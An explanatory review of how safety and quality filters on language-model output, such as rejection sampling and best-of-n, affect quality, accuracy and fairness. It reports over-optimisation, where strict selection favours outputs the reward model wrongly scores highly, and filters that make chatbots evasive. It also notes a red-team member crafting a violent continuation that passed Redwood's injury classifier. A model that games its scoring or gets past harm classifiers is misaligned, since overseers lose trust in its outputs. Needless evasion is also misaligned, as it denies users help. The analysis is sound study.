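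Errors at that rate would not matter much. If contractors picked the worse continuation in 15% of comparisons, which counts every borderline case as a mistake, the true win rate would be about 49.1% instead of 49.4%. For the true win rate to be as low as 48%, contractors would have had to choose wrongly in about 35% of comparisons, while guessing at random would be wrong in 50%.

But a check by the researchers is weaker evidence than a comparison between independent raters. Ziegler did not report whether the researchers had seen the contractors' answers before judging the pairs, and seeing them would have made agreement more likely. He acknowledged that they had no figures for how often two raters agreed on the same pair and that such figures would be useful. These figures would help show whether accepted and rejected continuations were equally good or whether raters found it hard to tell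 which was better.

The generator's weakness may also have brought the ratings closer to even. Many of its sentences made little sense, such as one that described a mirror as cracked just "enough to see what the mirror looked like". When both continuations are poor, a preference between them is close to random, and filtering can't lower the quality much. Raters might have clearer preferences between the outputs of a 2026 model, but it is hard to predict whether they would prefer the accepted or the rejected ones.

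### What the raters could not judge

Contractors saw one sentence at a time, so they could not tell whether filtering made a whole story worse. Ziegler told Filan that looking only one sentence ahead was perhaps "easy mode". He expected a story that the system wrote sentence by sentence to become rather boring, because the classifier had learned from many violent scenes, and the generator would have to continue such scenes without injuries.

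The paper also warns that filtering might reduce quality more in longer stories. The filter has many more chances to change a long text. If the classifier rejected 30% of sentences independently, only about 3% of unfiltered ten-sentence stories would pass without a rejection. In practice, rejections would probably cluster in violent stories, so more of the peaceful ones would pass unchanged. Even so, far more comparisons would involve text changed by the filter than with short texts, and each change would affect the rest of the story.

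Comparing single outputs also can't reveal sameness across outputs. If every fight in fifty stories ends in a last-minute escape, a reader who sees only one of those stories may find the ending reasonable and won't notice the repetition.

Shlegeris had warned at the start of the project that "better almost 50% of the time" was a badly behaved way of defining equal quality. In the comments, one participant explained that preferences between text generators can be circular. Suppose that three systems produce text whose quality varies at random, with each value equally likely:

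- System A produces text of quality 2, 4 or 9.
- System B produces text of quality 1, 6 or 8.
- System C produces text of quality 3, 5 or 7.

If raters always choose the better text, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. Each system therefore counts as better than one of the others and worse than the other.

Shlegeris thought the problem was harmless in Redwood's case because the team always compared its filters with the same unfiltered generator. This avoids circular results, but it limits what the win rates can show. Even if the ratings were free of noise, people might not prefer the text from a filter with a 49.6% win rate to the text from one with a 49.2% win rate. A win rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing text is. A filtered system that is slightly better on 51 prompts out of 100 and writes gibberish on the other 49 has a win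 rate of 51%.

Ziegler and colleagues thought it plausible that a filter could reject half of all candidates without a serious loss of quality on most open-ended writing tasks, as long as safety and quality did not strongly conflict. They did not expect every important task to be so easy. The conference version of the paper, however, leaves other open-ended tasks to future work.

### Redwood's later assessment

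In a September 2022 retrospective, Redwood Research said that it had fallen well short of its original aim, which was a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. Failures still turned up in random samples, and the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. It added a note to its earlier announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for somewhat weak results.

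These criticisms were about safety, and the retrospective did not withdraw the win rates. But it made them less impressive, because the filter that had reduced quality so little was less reliable than it had seemed. After the paper came out, a member of the team used Redwood's editing tools to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, well below the thresholds of 0.17% to 0.21%, so the filter would have accepted it. Finding this example took about 40 minutes.

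Redwood could not have solved the problem by making the filter stricter, either. Rejecting that continuation would have required a threshold of 0.10% or lower, and the team had already chosen the lowest threshold that kept the win rate's confidence interval above 48%. Redwood would have had to accept a greater loss of quality or train a better classifier. The retrospective also favoured changing the task, for example by counting an injury only if the text describes it vividly, so that a model would no longer fail just for missing a hint. A narrower definition would probably also reduce false positives, since a filter that has to catch every hint of an injury will reject many ambiguous but harmless sentences.

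A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the task made a very low threshold an easy solution, because rejecting harmless sentences had almost no downside. They suggested choosing a task where both kinds of error matter, so that improvements in the classifier would be easier to measure. Ziegler replied that this might have been wise, although the classifiers had performed about equally well at more lenient thresholds too.

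## Do other harm filters leave quality intact, and whose text do they reject?

Redwood tested a filter for only one harm, injuries, and only in fan fiction. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Facebook, Google and Anthropic tried filters for insults, hate speech and unsafe advice on web text and in chatbots. Average quality ratings mostly didn't fall, but in the chatbot tests, people judged quality on ordinary conversations, where the filters seldom intervened. Toxicity classifiers also made more mistakes on text about minority groups or in their dialects, which may not show up in an average rating.

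### A toxicity filter on web text

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind built a filter for toxic language, which they defined as language rude or disrespectful enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. They generated text with a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their classifier was BERT, a small language model, which they trained further on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

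The program drew up to four continuations for each prompt and stopped at the first one that the classifier scored below 0.01. If the classifier rejected all four, the program returned the one with the lowest score. Every prompt therefore got an answer, but some toxic text got through.

The researchers tested the filter on prompts from English web pages and drew 25 continuations for each. Perspective API, a separate toxicity classifier, scored the results. Filtering reduced the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 from 0.44 to 0.05 for non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.31 for toxic ones. The shares look high because one such continuation out of 25 was enough for a prompt to count. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally risky, Perspective API would have scored about 2.3% of single continuations above 0.5 without the filter and 0.2% with it.

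Human raters also judged 300 continuations from each system, with at least three raters for each continuation. They marked whether the text was comprehensible, grammatical, and consistent with the prompt in topic and style. The filter barely changed their ratings. Comprehensibility stayed at 0.98, consistency rose from 0.92 to 0.93, and grammar fell from 0.98 to 0.97. The largest change from any method in the study was a 0.04 rise in consistency, from a different method that steers the generator as it writes.

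These ratings are weaker evidence than Redwood's win rates. With 300 samples per system, a real drop of three or four points in consistency could easily have gone undetected. The questions were also easy to satisfy, because a dull continuation can still be grammatical, comprehensible and on topic. Unfiltered text scored 98% on two of the three questions, which left little room for one system to do better than another.

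Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the training data, with much worse results. They removed toxic documents from C4, the web pages the generator had learned from, and trained new models on the rest. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents, and the resulting model scored 34.9% on LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use the context of a long passage. The same model trained on all of C4 scored 50.1%, and a model with less than a third as many parameters, also trained on all of C4, scored 41.9%.

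The researchers reported LAMBADA scores only for models with filtered training data, so the drop doesn't show whether the output filter would have lowered benchmark accuracy. A model trained on a fifth of the documents learns less, whereas an output filter doesn't change the generator.

### Chatbots that change the subject

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) added filters to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. A classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flags either, the program changes the subject instead of drawing another reply. In one test conversation, when a user called old people gross, the filtered chatbot offered to talk about the singer Gary Numan.

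To measure safety, the team used 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive. Three raters judged each new reply. To measure quality, other raters read pairs of ordinary conversations, one with the filtered chatbot and one with the unfiltered, and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. The last column of the table shows how often each filter changed the subject in those ordinary conversations.

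| Filter | Acceptable replies to provocation | Raters preferring the filtered chatbot | Replies replaced in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Safety classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Safety and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Provocation-trained and topic classifiers | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

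Only the topic classifier alone, which steers away from subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, did significantly worse than the unfiltered chatbot. Xu, Ju and colleagues recommended the safety classifier trained on provocations. In their view, it gave strong protection without making the chatbot less engaging.

That conclusion holds for ordinary conversation, but mainly because the recommended filter replaced only about one reply in 300 there, so raters were comparing two nearly identical chatbots. Redwood's filter rejected more than a quarter of continuations, so its raters had many more differences to judge.

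The preference figures are also noisy. The topic classifier replaced 8.0% of replies with or without the safety classifier, yet 37% of raters preferred the filtered chatbot in one case and 50% in the other. The team said it wasn't clear why. Since two filters that intervene equally often can differ by 13 points, a score of 45% or 47% is weak evidence about quality.

The wording of the replacement probably matters too. The team also trained versions of BlenderBot to produce the replacement replies with no filter at deployment. Raters preferred the version that changed the subject 46% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. They preferred the version that apologised and said it wasn't sure what to say 40% of the time, which was significantly below half.

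*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot that generated several candidate replies and discarded those with low predicted safety. It then ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were likely to be, and showed the top one. The same model, with up to 137 billion parameters, wrote and scored the replies.

The share of replies that raters found safe rose from 88.0% for the pretrained model to 94.6% for the filtered system. Quality also rose, with sensible replies going from 80.2% to 92.8%, specific ones from 49.8% to 77.1%, and interesting ones from 15.8% to 23.2%.

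These gains don't show that the safety filter left quality intact. Google had also trained the generator further on 800,000 turns of dialogue selected for safety and quality, and the ranking step favoured good replies. Those changes would have hidden a loss of several points from the filter. The ratings do show that a chatbot with a safety filter can be much better than the pretrained model it came from, if its developers also improve it in other ways.

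LaMDA's raters, like BlenderBot's, judged safety and quality on different conversations. They rated safety on conversations that included deliberate attempts to provoke the chatbot, and quality on a standard set of short dialogues. A safety filter acts mostly on replies to sensitive or hostile messages, and neither study measured the quality of those replies.

### Evasive replies

Quality on sensitive messages matters because a filter can make a chatbot safer simply by making it evasive. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an Anthropic study, people tried to provoke language models into harmful replies. Rejection sampling made the models harder to attack than prompting or training on human feedback did, but the researchers thought this might be because the replies tended to be evasive. They formed this impression from reading the replies and did not measure evasiveness.

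Selecting outputs for harmlessness is likely to favor evasive ones. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the generator gives a useful answer 90% of the time and a vague one 10% of the time. The classifier accepts all the vague answers but rejects half of the useful ones because they name chemicals. Rejection sampling then raises the share of vague answers from 10% to 18%.

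The effect is much stronger with best-of-n ranked by harmlessness. If the classifier always ranks vague answers as safest, best-of-10 returns a vague answer whenever the batch contains at least one, which happens 65% of the time. Lowering a rejection threshold can have a similar effect. If the classifier accepted only 5% of useful answers but all the vague ones, 69% of the answers users saw would be vague.

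Safety ratings can't reveal this problem, since an evasive reply is safe, and some quality ratings miss it too. Thoppilan and colleagues describe a program that replies "I don't know" to all questions and "Ok" to all statements. Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, more than for some large chatbots of the time, so Thoppilan and colleagues also asked whether replies were specific and interesting. Welbl and colleagues' questions about grammar, comprehensibility and consistency could similarly have missed a shift towards vaguer text.

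### Who bears the false positives

A classifier produces more false positives on some kinds of text than on others. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. Many people who label training data are unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for toxic language. Many genuinely toxic comments also attack minority groups, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on this data learns to treat the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity.

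Welbl and colleagues found this pattern in Perspective API. Only 0.7% of their unfiltered generator's continuations contained the word "gay", but 4.1% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 did. A continuation with that word was therefore about six times as likely as average to score that high. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

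They also found that Perspective API gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African-American English and 15.4% of tweets in what researchers call White-Aligned English. This gap could partly reflect a real difference between the two sets of tweets, so it doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong.

When the unfiltered generator was prompted with tweets, Perspective API flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 72% of the prompts in African-American English, compared with 59% of the others. But when people rated 100 continuations for each dialect, the average toxicity was nearly the same, at 0.11 and 0.10. These ratings make classifier error a more likely explanation for the gap in flagging. The samples were small, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, so a moderate difference in toxicity could still exist.

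Most of the study's results on particular groups are for models trained on filtered data, but an appendix reports how much the output filter raises loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people, at several thresholds. The figures below are upper bounds, in nats per token, and assume that the filter still accepts a sentence that fails the classifier one time in a hundred million.

| Sentences about | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.01 |
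|---|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Female actors | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| European Americans | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Asian Americans | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| African Americans | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

These seemingly small rises imply many rejections. The upper bound adds 18.4 nats for each rejected sentence, spread over its tokens, and nothing for accepted ones. If the sentences averaged 30 tokens, the filter would have rejected about a third of those about European Americans (a rise of 0.21) and about half of those about Hispanic Americans (a rise of 0.30). Toxic sentences are rare on Wikipedia, so nearly all of these rejections would be false positives.

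Welbl and colleagues used the 0.01 threshold in their sampling experiment. At 0.05, the largest rise was for sentences about African Americans, so the group that a filter affects most can change with its strictness. The researchers gave no margins of error for these figures, and differences in sentence length could explain some of the gaps.

Human ratings suggest that readers notice the effect on dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues took 50 tweets in each dialect and had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, continue the first half of each tweet. One method for reducing toxicity was best-of-10, which kept the least toxic of ten continuations. The others changed the model or steered its output during generation. Crowdworkers compared each method's output with ordinary GPT-2 text for toxicity, fluency, topic and style.

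All the methods reduced toxicity, but raters found the filtered text less fluent than the ordinary text. Quality was even worse for prompts in African-American English, with the largest drop in how well the text kept to the topic. This held for every method, including the output filter. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 50 prompts per dialect.

The drop is also hard to apply directly to threshold filters like Redwood's. Returning the least toxic of ten texts can change the output even when all ten are harmless, whereas a threshold filter would have accepted the first. The study's most striking figure comes from a test that left out the output filter. With one strong steering method, the model became almost 400 times worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than tweets in White-Aligned English, as measured by perplexity, a standard measure of prediction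 error.

Blocking causes a similar problem because the user gets no answer on the blocked subject. Xu, Pathak and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They also warn that speakers of African-American English may have to switch dialects to get a chatbot to work properly.

### Why average ratings miss this

Average false positive rates, like average win rates, can hide losses on a small share of prompts. Suppose a filter rejects 27.9% of harmless replies in African-American English and 15.4% of all other harmless replies, and one reply in 20 is in African-American English. The overall false positive rate is then 16.0%, and a developer who saw only that figure couldn't tell that the rate for African-American English was nearly twice the rate for other replies.

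In practice, the share may be far smaller than one in 20. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in African-American English. Each of Redwood's final tests used 5,000 prompts, and a random sample of that many C4 documents would contain about four in African-American English. Even if raters disliked every filtered continuation of those four, the average would hardly change.

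A larger sample would not solve the problem if the raters share the classifier's bias. People who mistake a dialect for toxic language when they label training data may do the same when they compare outputs, and prefer text without the dialect. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remind their raters to consider dialect, which other researchers had proposed as a way to reduce this bias. Thoppilan and colleagues say that they did not examine patterns of disagreement between raters, and that their raters may not fully reflect the people who would use LaMDA.

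These human ratings are all from 2020 to 2022, when the generators were much weaker than those of 2026, so they can't show how people would rate a current model's filtered answers. The affected groups may have changed too. For instance, the false positives of Anthropic's 2026 biology filter fell on people with harmless questions about biology.

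## What happens when the filter selects for quality?

A filter that scores outputs for quality instead of harm can improve the text that people receive. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2020) showed this with true rejection sampling in *Adding A Filter Based on The Discriminator to Improve Unconditional Text Generation*. They trained a classifier to tell real sentences from generated ones, and used it to reject generated sentences that looked artificial. They then tested how well a newly trained classifier could tell the two apart. On a set of image captions, its error rate was 32.5% without the filter and 40.8% when the filter accepted one draw in five. An error rate of 50% would mean it was guessing. More than half of the improvement came from rejecting 20% of draws.

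Most later work on quality uses best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n outputs. It has produced much larger gains than these, but it can make outputs worse if the score is flawed and n is too large.

### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a particular output, so u is 0.5 for a median output and close to 1 for one of the best. If one of the n draws is this output, best-of-n selects it when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be this output, so best-of-n makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it is in a single draw. With n = 4, a median output becomes half as likely and the best outputs become almost four times as likely.

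The KL divergence follows in three steps:

1. It is the average, over the outputs that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of that ratio, which is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u.
2. For a returned output, u is the highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. The average of ln u is then −1/n.
3. The KL divergence is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The table compares best-of-n with a rejection-sampling filter that has the same KL divergence. The last column gives the win rate best-of-n would have against a single draw if raters always agreed with the score. This rate is n/(n + 1), because the single draw has one chance in n + 1 of scoring highest among all the outputs.

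| n | KL divergence (nats) | Acceptance rate with the same divergence | Win rate with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4% | 98% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1% | 99.6% |

Redwood allowed a divergence of 0.5 nats while training its classifiers, which is more than best-of-3 produces and less than best-of-4 does. The divergence grows slowly with n, since doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats.

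Later work found that the formula is an upper bound, exact only if the generator never produces the same output twice. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the ratio for the general case. A repeated output occupies a range of ranks instead of a single point, and its ratio is the average of n·u^(n−1) over that range. This averaging can only reduce the divergence. For example, if a generator has two equally likely answers, best-of-64 almost always returns the better one, roughly doubling its probability. The divergence is about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17. For long answers that almost never repeat, the difference is negligible.

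### Early gains in preference and accuracy

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references to questions from a Reddit forum. They used best-of-n selection, which they called rejection sampling. The largest version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one rated highest by a reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons.

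Raters preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They also preferred it to answers by the people who had demonstrated the task 56% of the time, and to Reddit's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of selection.

A win rate of 68% is a large gain, but a perfect reward model would have reached 67% by choosing between just two answers. Ties and disagreements between raters explain part of the shortfall. The rest suggests that the reward model often misjudged which answers people would prefer.

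The team also trained the generator directly against the same reward model with reinforcement learning, which gave a lower win rate of 58%. Reward models tend to be most reliable on the kind of text they were trained on, and one of the team's explanations was that this one may have been harder for the original and best-of-n systems to exploit because it was trained mostly on their outputs.

The reward model could also favour answers for the wrong reasons. Nakano and colleagues found that raters struggled to spot subtle falsehoods, and warned that their method encouraged a model to choose references that raters would find convincing, even if these did not fairly reflect the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the system's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than ordinary GPT-3, but it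 also had web access and further training, so the improvement can't be attributed to selection alone.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) selected for correctness instead of preference. They built GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They generated 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution as correct or wrong by its final answer, and trained a verifier (a classifier that estimates whether a solution is correct) on the labeled solutions. At test time, the system generated 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

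With this method, a generator with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered only once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that selection improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. But accuracy rose only up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to larger searches being more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

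Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer made the system less dependent on any one of them. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

### How a flawed score helps and then hurts

An invented example shows why accuracy can rise and then fall. A school shop has three boxes of 12 pencils and sells five pencils. How many are left? The generator produces three kinds of answer:

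- 30% of answers are correct, and the verifier scores them 0.7.
- 69% contain an obvious slip, and the verifier scores them 0.2.
- 1% are long and confident but reach the wrong number, and the verifier scores them 0.9.

Best-of-n returns a confident wrong answer whenever it draws at least one. Otherwise it returns a correct answer if it has drawn one.

| n | Correct | Obvious slip | Confident but wrong | Average score |
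|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 73% | 23% | 4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.71 |
| 64 | 53% | 0% | 47% | 0.79 |
| 256 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 0.88 |

At first, drawing more answers mostly replaces obvious slips with correct answers. By n = 10, few slips remain, and further draws mainly replace correct answers with confident wrong ones. From n = 120, best-of-n is less accurate than a single draw. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at the score would choose the largest n.

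Filtering by a threshold on the same score can do better than best-of-n or much worse. The filter keeps outputs that score above the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 31% of draws, and 97% of the accepted answers are correct. A threshold of 0.8 accepts 1% of draws, and all of them are wrong. The 0.5 threshold beats best-of-n at any n here, but the developer would have to know where to set it.

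### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The many precise quality measurements they needed would have required a very large number of human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's labels. They then selected outputs with a proxy and checked their true quality with the gold model.

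As selection grew stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises this result in terms of KL divergence, with the gold score at first rising in proportion to the square root of the divergence. If d is that square root, the best-of-n curve is αd − βd², where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence.

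On this curve, raising n past the peak loses little of the gain at first. If the gain peaks at n = 64, best-of-256 still keeps 96% of it, and the gain doesn't disappear until n is about 890,000. But the experiment measures gains by another model's scores and treats that model's mistakes as correct. The proxy may also be worse in practice than in a controlled experiment.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested best-of-n against known correct answers. For each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, they stored 512 answers from each of three small open models, along with each answer's score and whether it was correct. They could then calculate accuracy for any n without generating more text, by counting the groups of n answers in which the top-scoring one was correct. At n = 256, the highest-scoring of the 512 answers is selected from half of these groups and the second-highest from a quarter, so accuracy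 depends on a few top-scoring answers to each question.

The researchers compared two reward models. With the weaker one, OASST, the average score rose steadily with n, but accuracy could peak and then fall. Compared with a single answer, best-of-256 raised the accuracy of Gemma (2 billion parameters) by 4.23 percentage points, but lowered that of Llama (3 billion) by 0.51 points and Qwen (4 billion) by 1.50. Llama's loss amounts to about seven questions and could easily be chance. Of the values tested, Qwen was most accurate at n = 1.

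The stronger reward model, Skywork, improved results for all three generators, including by 23.71 points for Gemma. Whether best-of-256 helps or hurts therefore depends on the combination of generator and score. A reward model that can detect a weak generator's obvious errors may not help choose between a stronger generator's answers.

Developers could choose n safely if they knew how accuracy changed with it, but this is difficult to estimate from limited data. Schweisthal and colleagues considered a developer who has marked only one answer to each of 3,973 questions. A marked answer is useful for estimating the accuracy of best-of-256 only if it happens to rank near the top for its question, so the effective sample size was about 25 questions.

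For Qwen with OASST, choosing the n with the highest estimated accuracy lowered accuracy in 73% of trials. A more cautious rule, which used n above 1 only if there was statistical evidence of an improvement, lowered accuracy in 14% of trials.

### Drawing until a check passes

For code, a system can keep generating programs until one passes a set of tests. Stroebl and colleagues (2024) note in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this method is appealing because a system with a perfect check could continue until it found a correct answer. But unit tests and language-model judges sometimes pass wrong answers.

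This method's accuracy levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct, because drawing more samples doesn't make it more selective, as it does with best-of-n. Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. Accuracy then levels off at 95% if the generator is right half the time, but at 17% if it is right only 1% of the time, however many samples it draws. More draws can't make up for a weak generator unless the tests are close to perfect.

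Iyengar found that wrong outputs from better generators pass a fixed set of checks more often. If the generator in the example improves from 50% to 60% correct, but the tests now pass 15% of its wrong programs, accuracy after filtering falls from 95% to 91%. Iyengar recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose each of nine judges has a 60% chance of accepting a convincing wrong answer. A majority will accept it 73% of the time, even if the judges decide independently. Majority voting reduces errors only on questions where each judge is right more often than not.

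### Is best-of-n the best way to use a score?

In a 2025 analysis, Audrey Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-n makes poor use of an imperfect reward model and that a more complicated method could do better. Sriraman and Block (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block co-wrote both papers.

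The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they measure success differently. The 2025 paper uses average true quality and assumes that the reward model's predictions have a small squared error. Sriraman and Block use win rate instead, and measure the reward model by how often it ranks two typical outputs differently from the true preference. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other method could guarantee a much better win rate from the same information than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

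Neither measure is right for every purpose. The 2025 argument depends on rare outputs whose true quality is far from the reward model's prediction. Such outputs can change average quality a lot but barely affect the win rate, which counts a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one equally. An operator worried about rare disasters therefore has little reason to be reassured by the newer result. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal under both.

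According to both papers, too large an n causes over-optimisation. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, so errors that are rare among typical outputs can become common among selected ones. If the reward model is wrong on 1% of comparisons between typical outputs, it could be wrong on up to about 10% of the comparisons that matter for best-of-10. In the pencil example, the confident wrong answer made up 1% of draws, but best-of-10 returned it 10% of the time.

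Sriraman and Block propose avoiding this growth by choosing at random from the top 1/M of outputs, where M is fixed. With M = 10, for example, a system could draw 1,000 outputs and return a random one from the top 100. Drawing 10,000 would locate the top tenth more accurately but wouldn't make the selection stricter. They prove that the ideal version of this method samples from the generator's distribution conditioned on the score being above a threshold, which is rejection sampling with an acceptance rate of 1/M.

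Their guarantee still gets worse as M increases, because with a stricter threshold, errors that pass the filter make up a larger share of the accepted outputs. Rejection sampling therefore prevents over-optimisation from drawing more samples, but not from setting the threshold too strictly. In the pencil example, accepting the top 31% of outputs gave 97% accuracy, while accepting the top 1% gave 0%.

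Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, offer another way to use more computation without selecting ever more strongly. Their method, QAlign, works as follows:

1. Generate one answer.
2. Pick a random point in it and have the generator rewrite everything after that point.
3. Compare the scores of the two versions. A higher score makes the program more likely to keep the new version, but it sometimes keeps one with a lower score. It also adjusts for differences in length.
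4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then return the most common final answer. For open-ended tasks, return the text most similar to the others.

With more repetitions, the versions that QAlign keeps approach a fixed distribution. High-scoring answers are more common in this distribution than in the generator's own output, but answers the generator rarely produces are still unlikely. In best-of-n, by contrast, a larger n always favours more extreme scores.

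Faria and Smith tested the method on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. All the results below use Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, as the generator, with 1,024 samples per question.

| Method | Average accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QAlign | 67.1% | 87.8% |
| Majority vote, with no reward model | 62.3% | 86.3% |
| Vote weighted by the reward model | 59.2% | 85.2% |
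| Best-of-n | 53.5% | 74.3% |

At this sample size, taking the most common answer worked better than taking the one the reward model rated highest. But best-of-n still seems to have improved on a single answer. Faria and Smith report that QAlign raised average accuracy by 57% relative to one generation, which implies that a single answer was right about 43% of the time. So over-optimisation had probably removed only part of the gain from best-of-n.

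QAlign's advantage over best-of-n also comes partly from voting, which protects against a single overrated answer. The weighted vote is a fairer comparison because it has the same target distribution as QAlign and combines many answers. QAlign beat the weighted vote by 7.9 points on average, but by only 2.6 on GSM8K. In a separate test on GSM8K, with a reward model trained for mathematics, QAlign briefly trailed best-of-n, whose error rate then began to rise.

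### What this means for a harm filter

These gains don't show that a harm filter would preserve quality or accuracy. WebGPT's answers improved because its reward model had learned to predict which answers people prefer, and Cobbe and colleagues' accuracy improved because their verifier had learned to predict whether a solution is correct. A harm classifier learns to predict neither, so it may not favour good answers.

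The losses are more relevant, because strict selection on any imperfect score can favour outputs that were scored wrongly. Suppose one output in 50,000 describes an injury so indirectly that an injury classifier gives it the lowest possible harm score. If a filter accepts 70% of outputs, about one in 35,000 accepted outputs will contain such an injury. If it accepts only the 1% with the lowest harm scores, one in 500 will. Making the filter stricter usually removes more harm than this effect adds, but only while harmful outputs tend to get higher harm scores than the harmless ones being rejected. A very strict threshold can also leave mostly evasive answers, as best-of-n sampling ranked by harmlessness does.

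A filter that rejects 30% of draws on every prompt selects much less strongly than best-of-64, with a KL divergence of only 0.36 nats. Severe over-optimisation is therefore less likely, but Qwen's results suggest that even weak selection can hurt. Accuracy fell by 0.28 points when Schweisthal and colleagues used a method that typically chose n = 4 for Qwen with OASST.

Real filters also reject far more outputs on some prompts than on others. If a harm filter accepts only 1% of samples on questions about poisons, the divergence from the unfiltered model on those questions is 4.6 nats, about the same as for best-of-256 sampling. Over-optimisation could then be severe on those questions even if the filter leaves most other answers unchanged.

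## Does a safety filter lower benchmark accuracy?

A harm classifier does not directly select for correct or wrong answers, so its effect on accuracy has to be measured. In 2026, Anthropic published some scores for the same model with and without its safety classifiers. The classifiers lowered scores by at most about half a percentage point on tests of bug fixing and computer use, and by three to five points on tests of command-line work. On graduate-level science questions, the outside evaluator Vals AI found that the filtered model scored 93% if a second model answered the refused questions and 56% if refusals counted as wrong. When a classifier is triggered, these systems refuse or hand the task to a second model rather than drawing another answer from the same model, so these results are only indirect evidence about rejection sampling.

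### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to score a pretrained model, such as Redwood's GPT-Neo, on standard benchmarks with and without rejection sampling by a harm classifier. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Welbl and colleagues had what they needed to run it in 2021, but reported benchmark accuracy only for models trained on filtered data.

Studies of "guardrails", the industry's term for filters around a model, often don't test whether the filter lowers accuracy. Ball and Haupt put four small open models behind Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers for helpfulness and harmfulness. A blocked answer automatically got the lowest helpfulness score. They compared each model before and after extra training, with the filter on both times, so their results don't show how much the filter itself reduced helpfulness.

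In their measurements before the extra training, 99–100% of outputs for benign prompts had a classifier score below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 80–93% for jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. The threshold was 0.5, and moving it anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 would have changed the decision on at most about 1% of the benign outputs. However, a classifier's decision can be wrong even when its score is close to 0 or 1.

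### Constitutional Classifiers and chemistry questions

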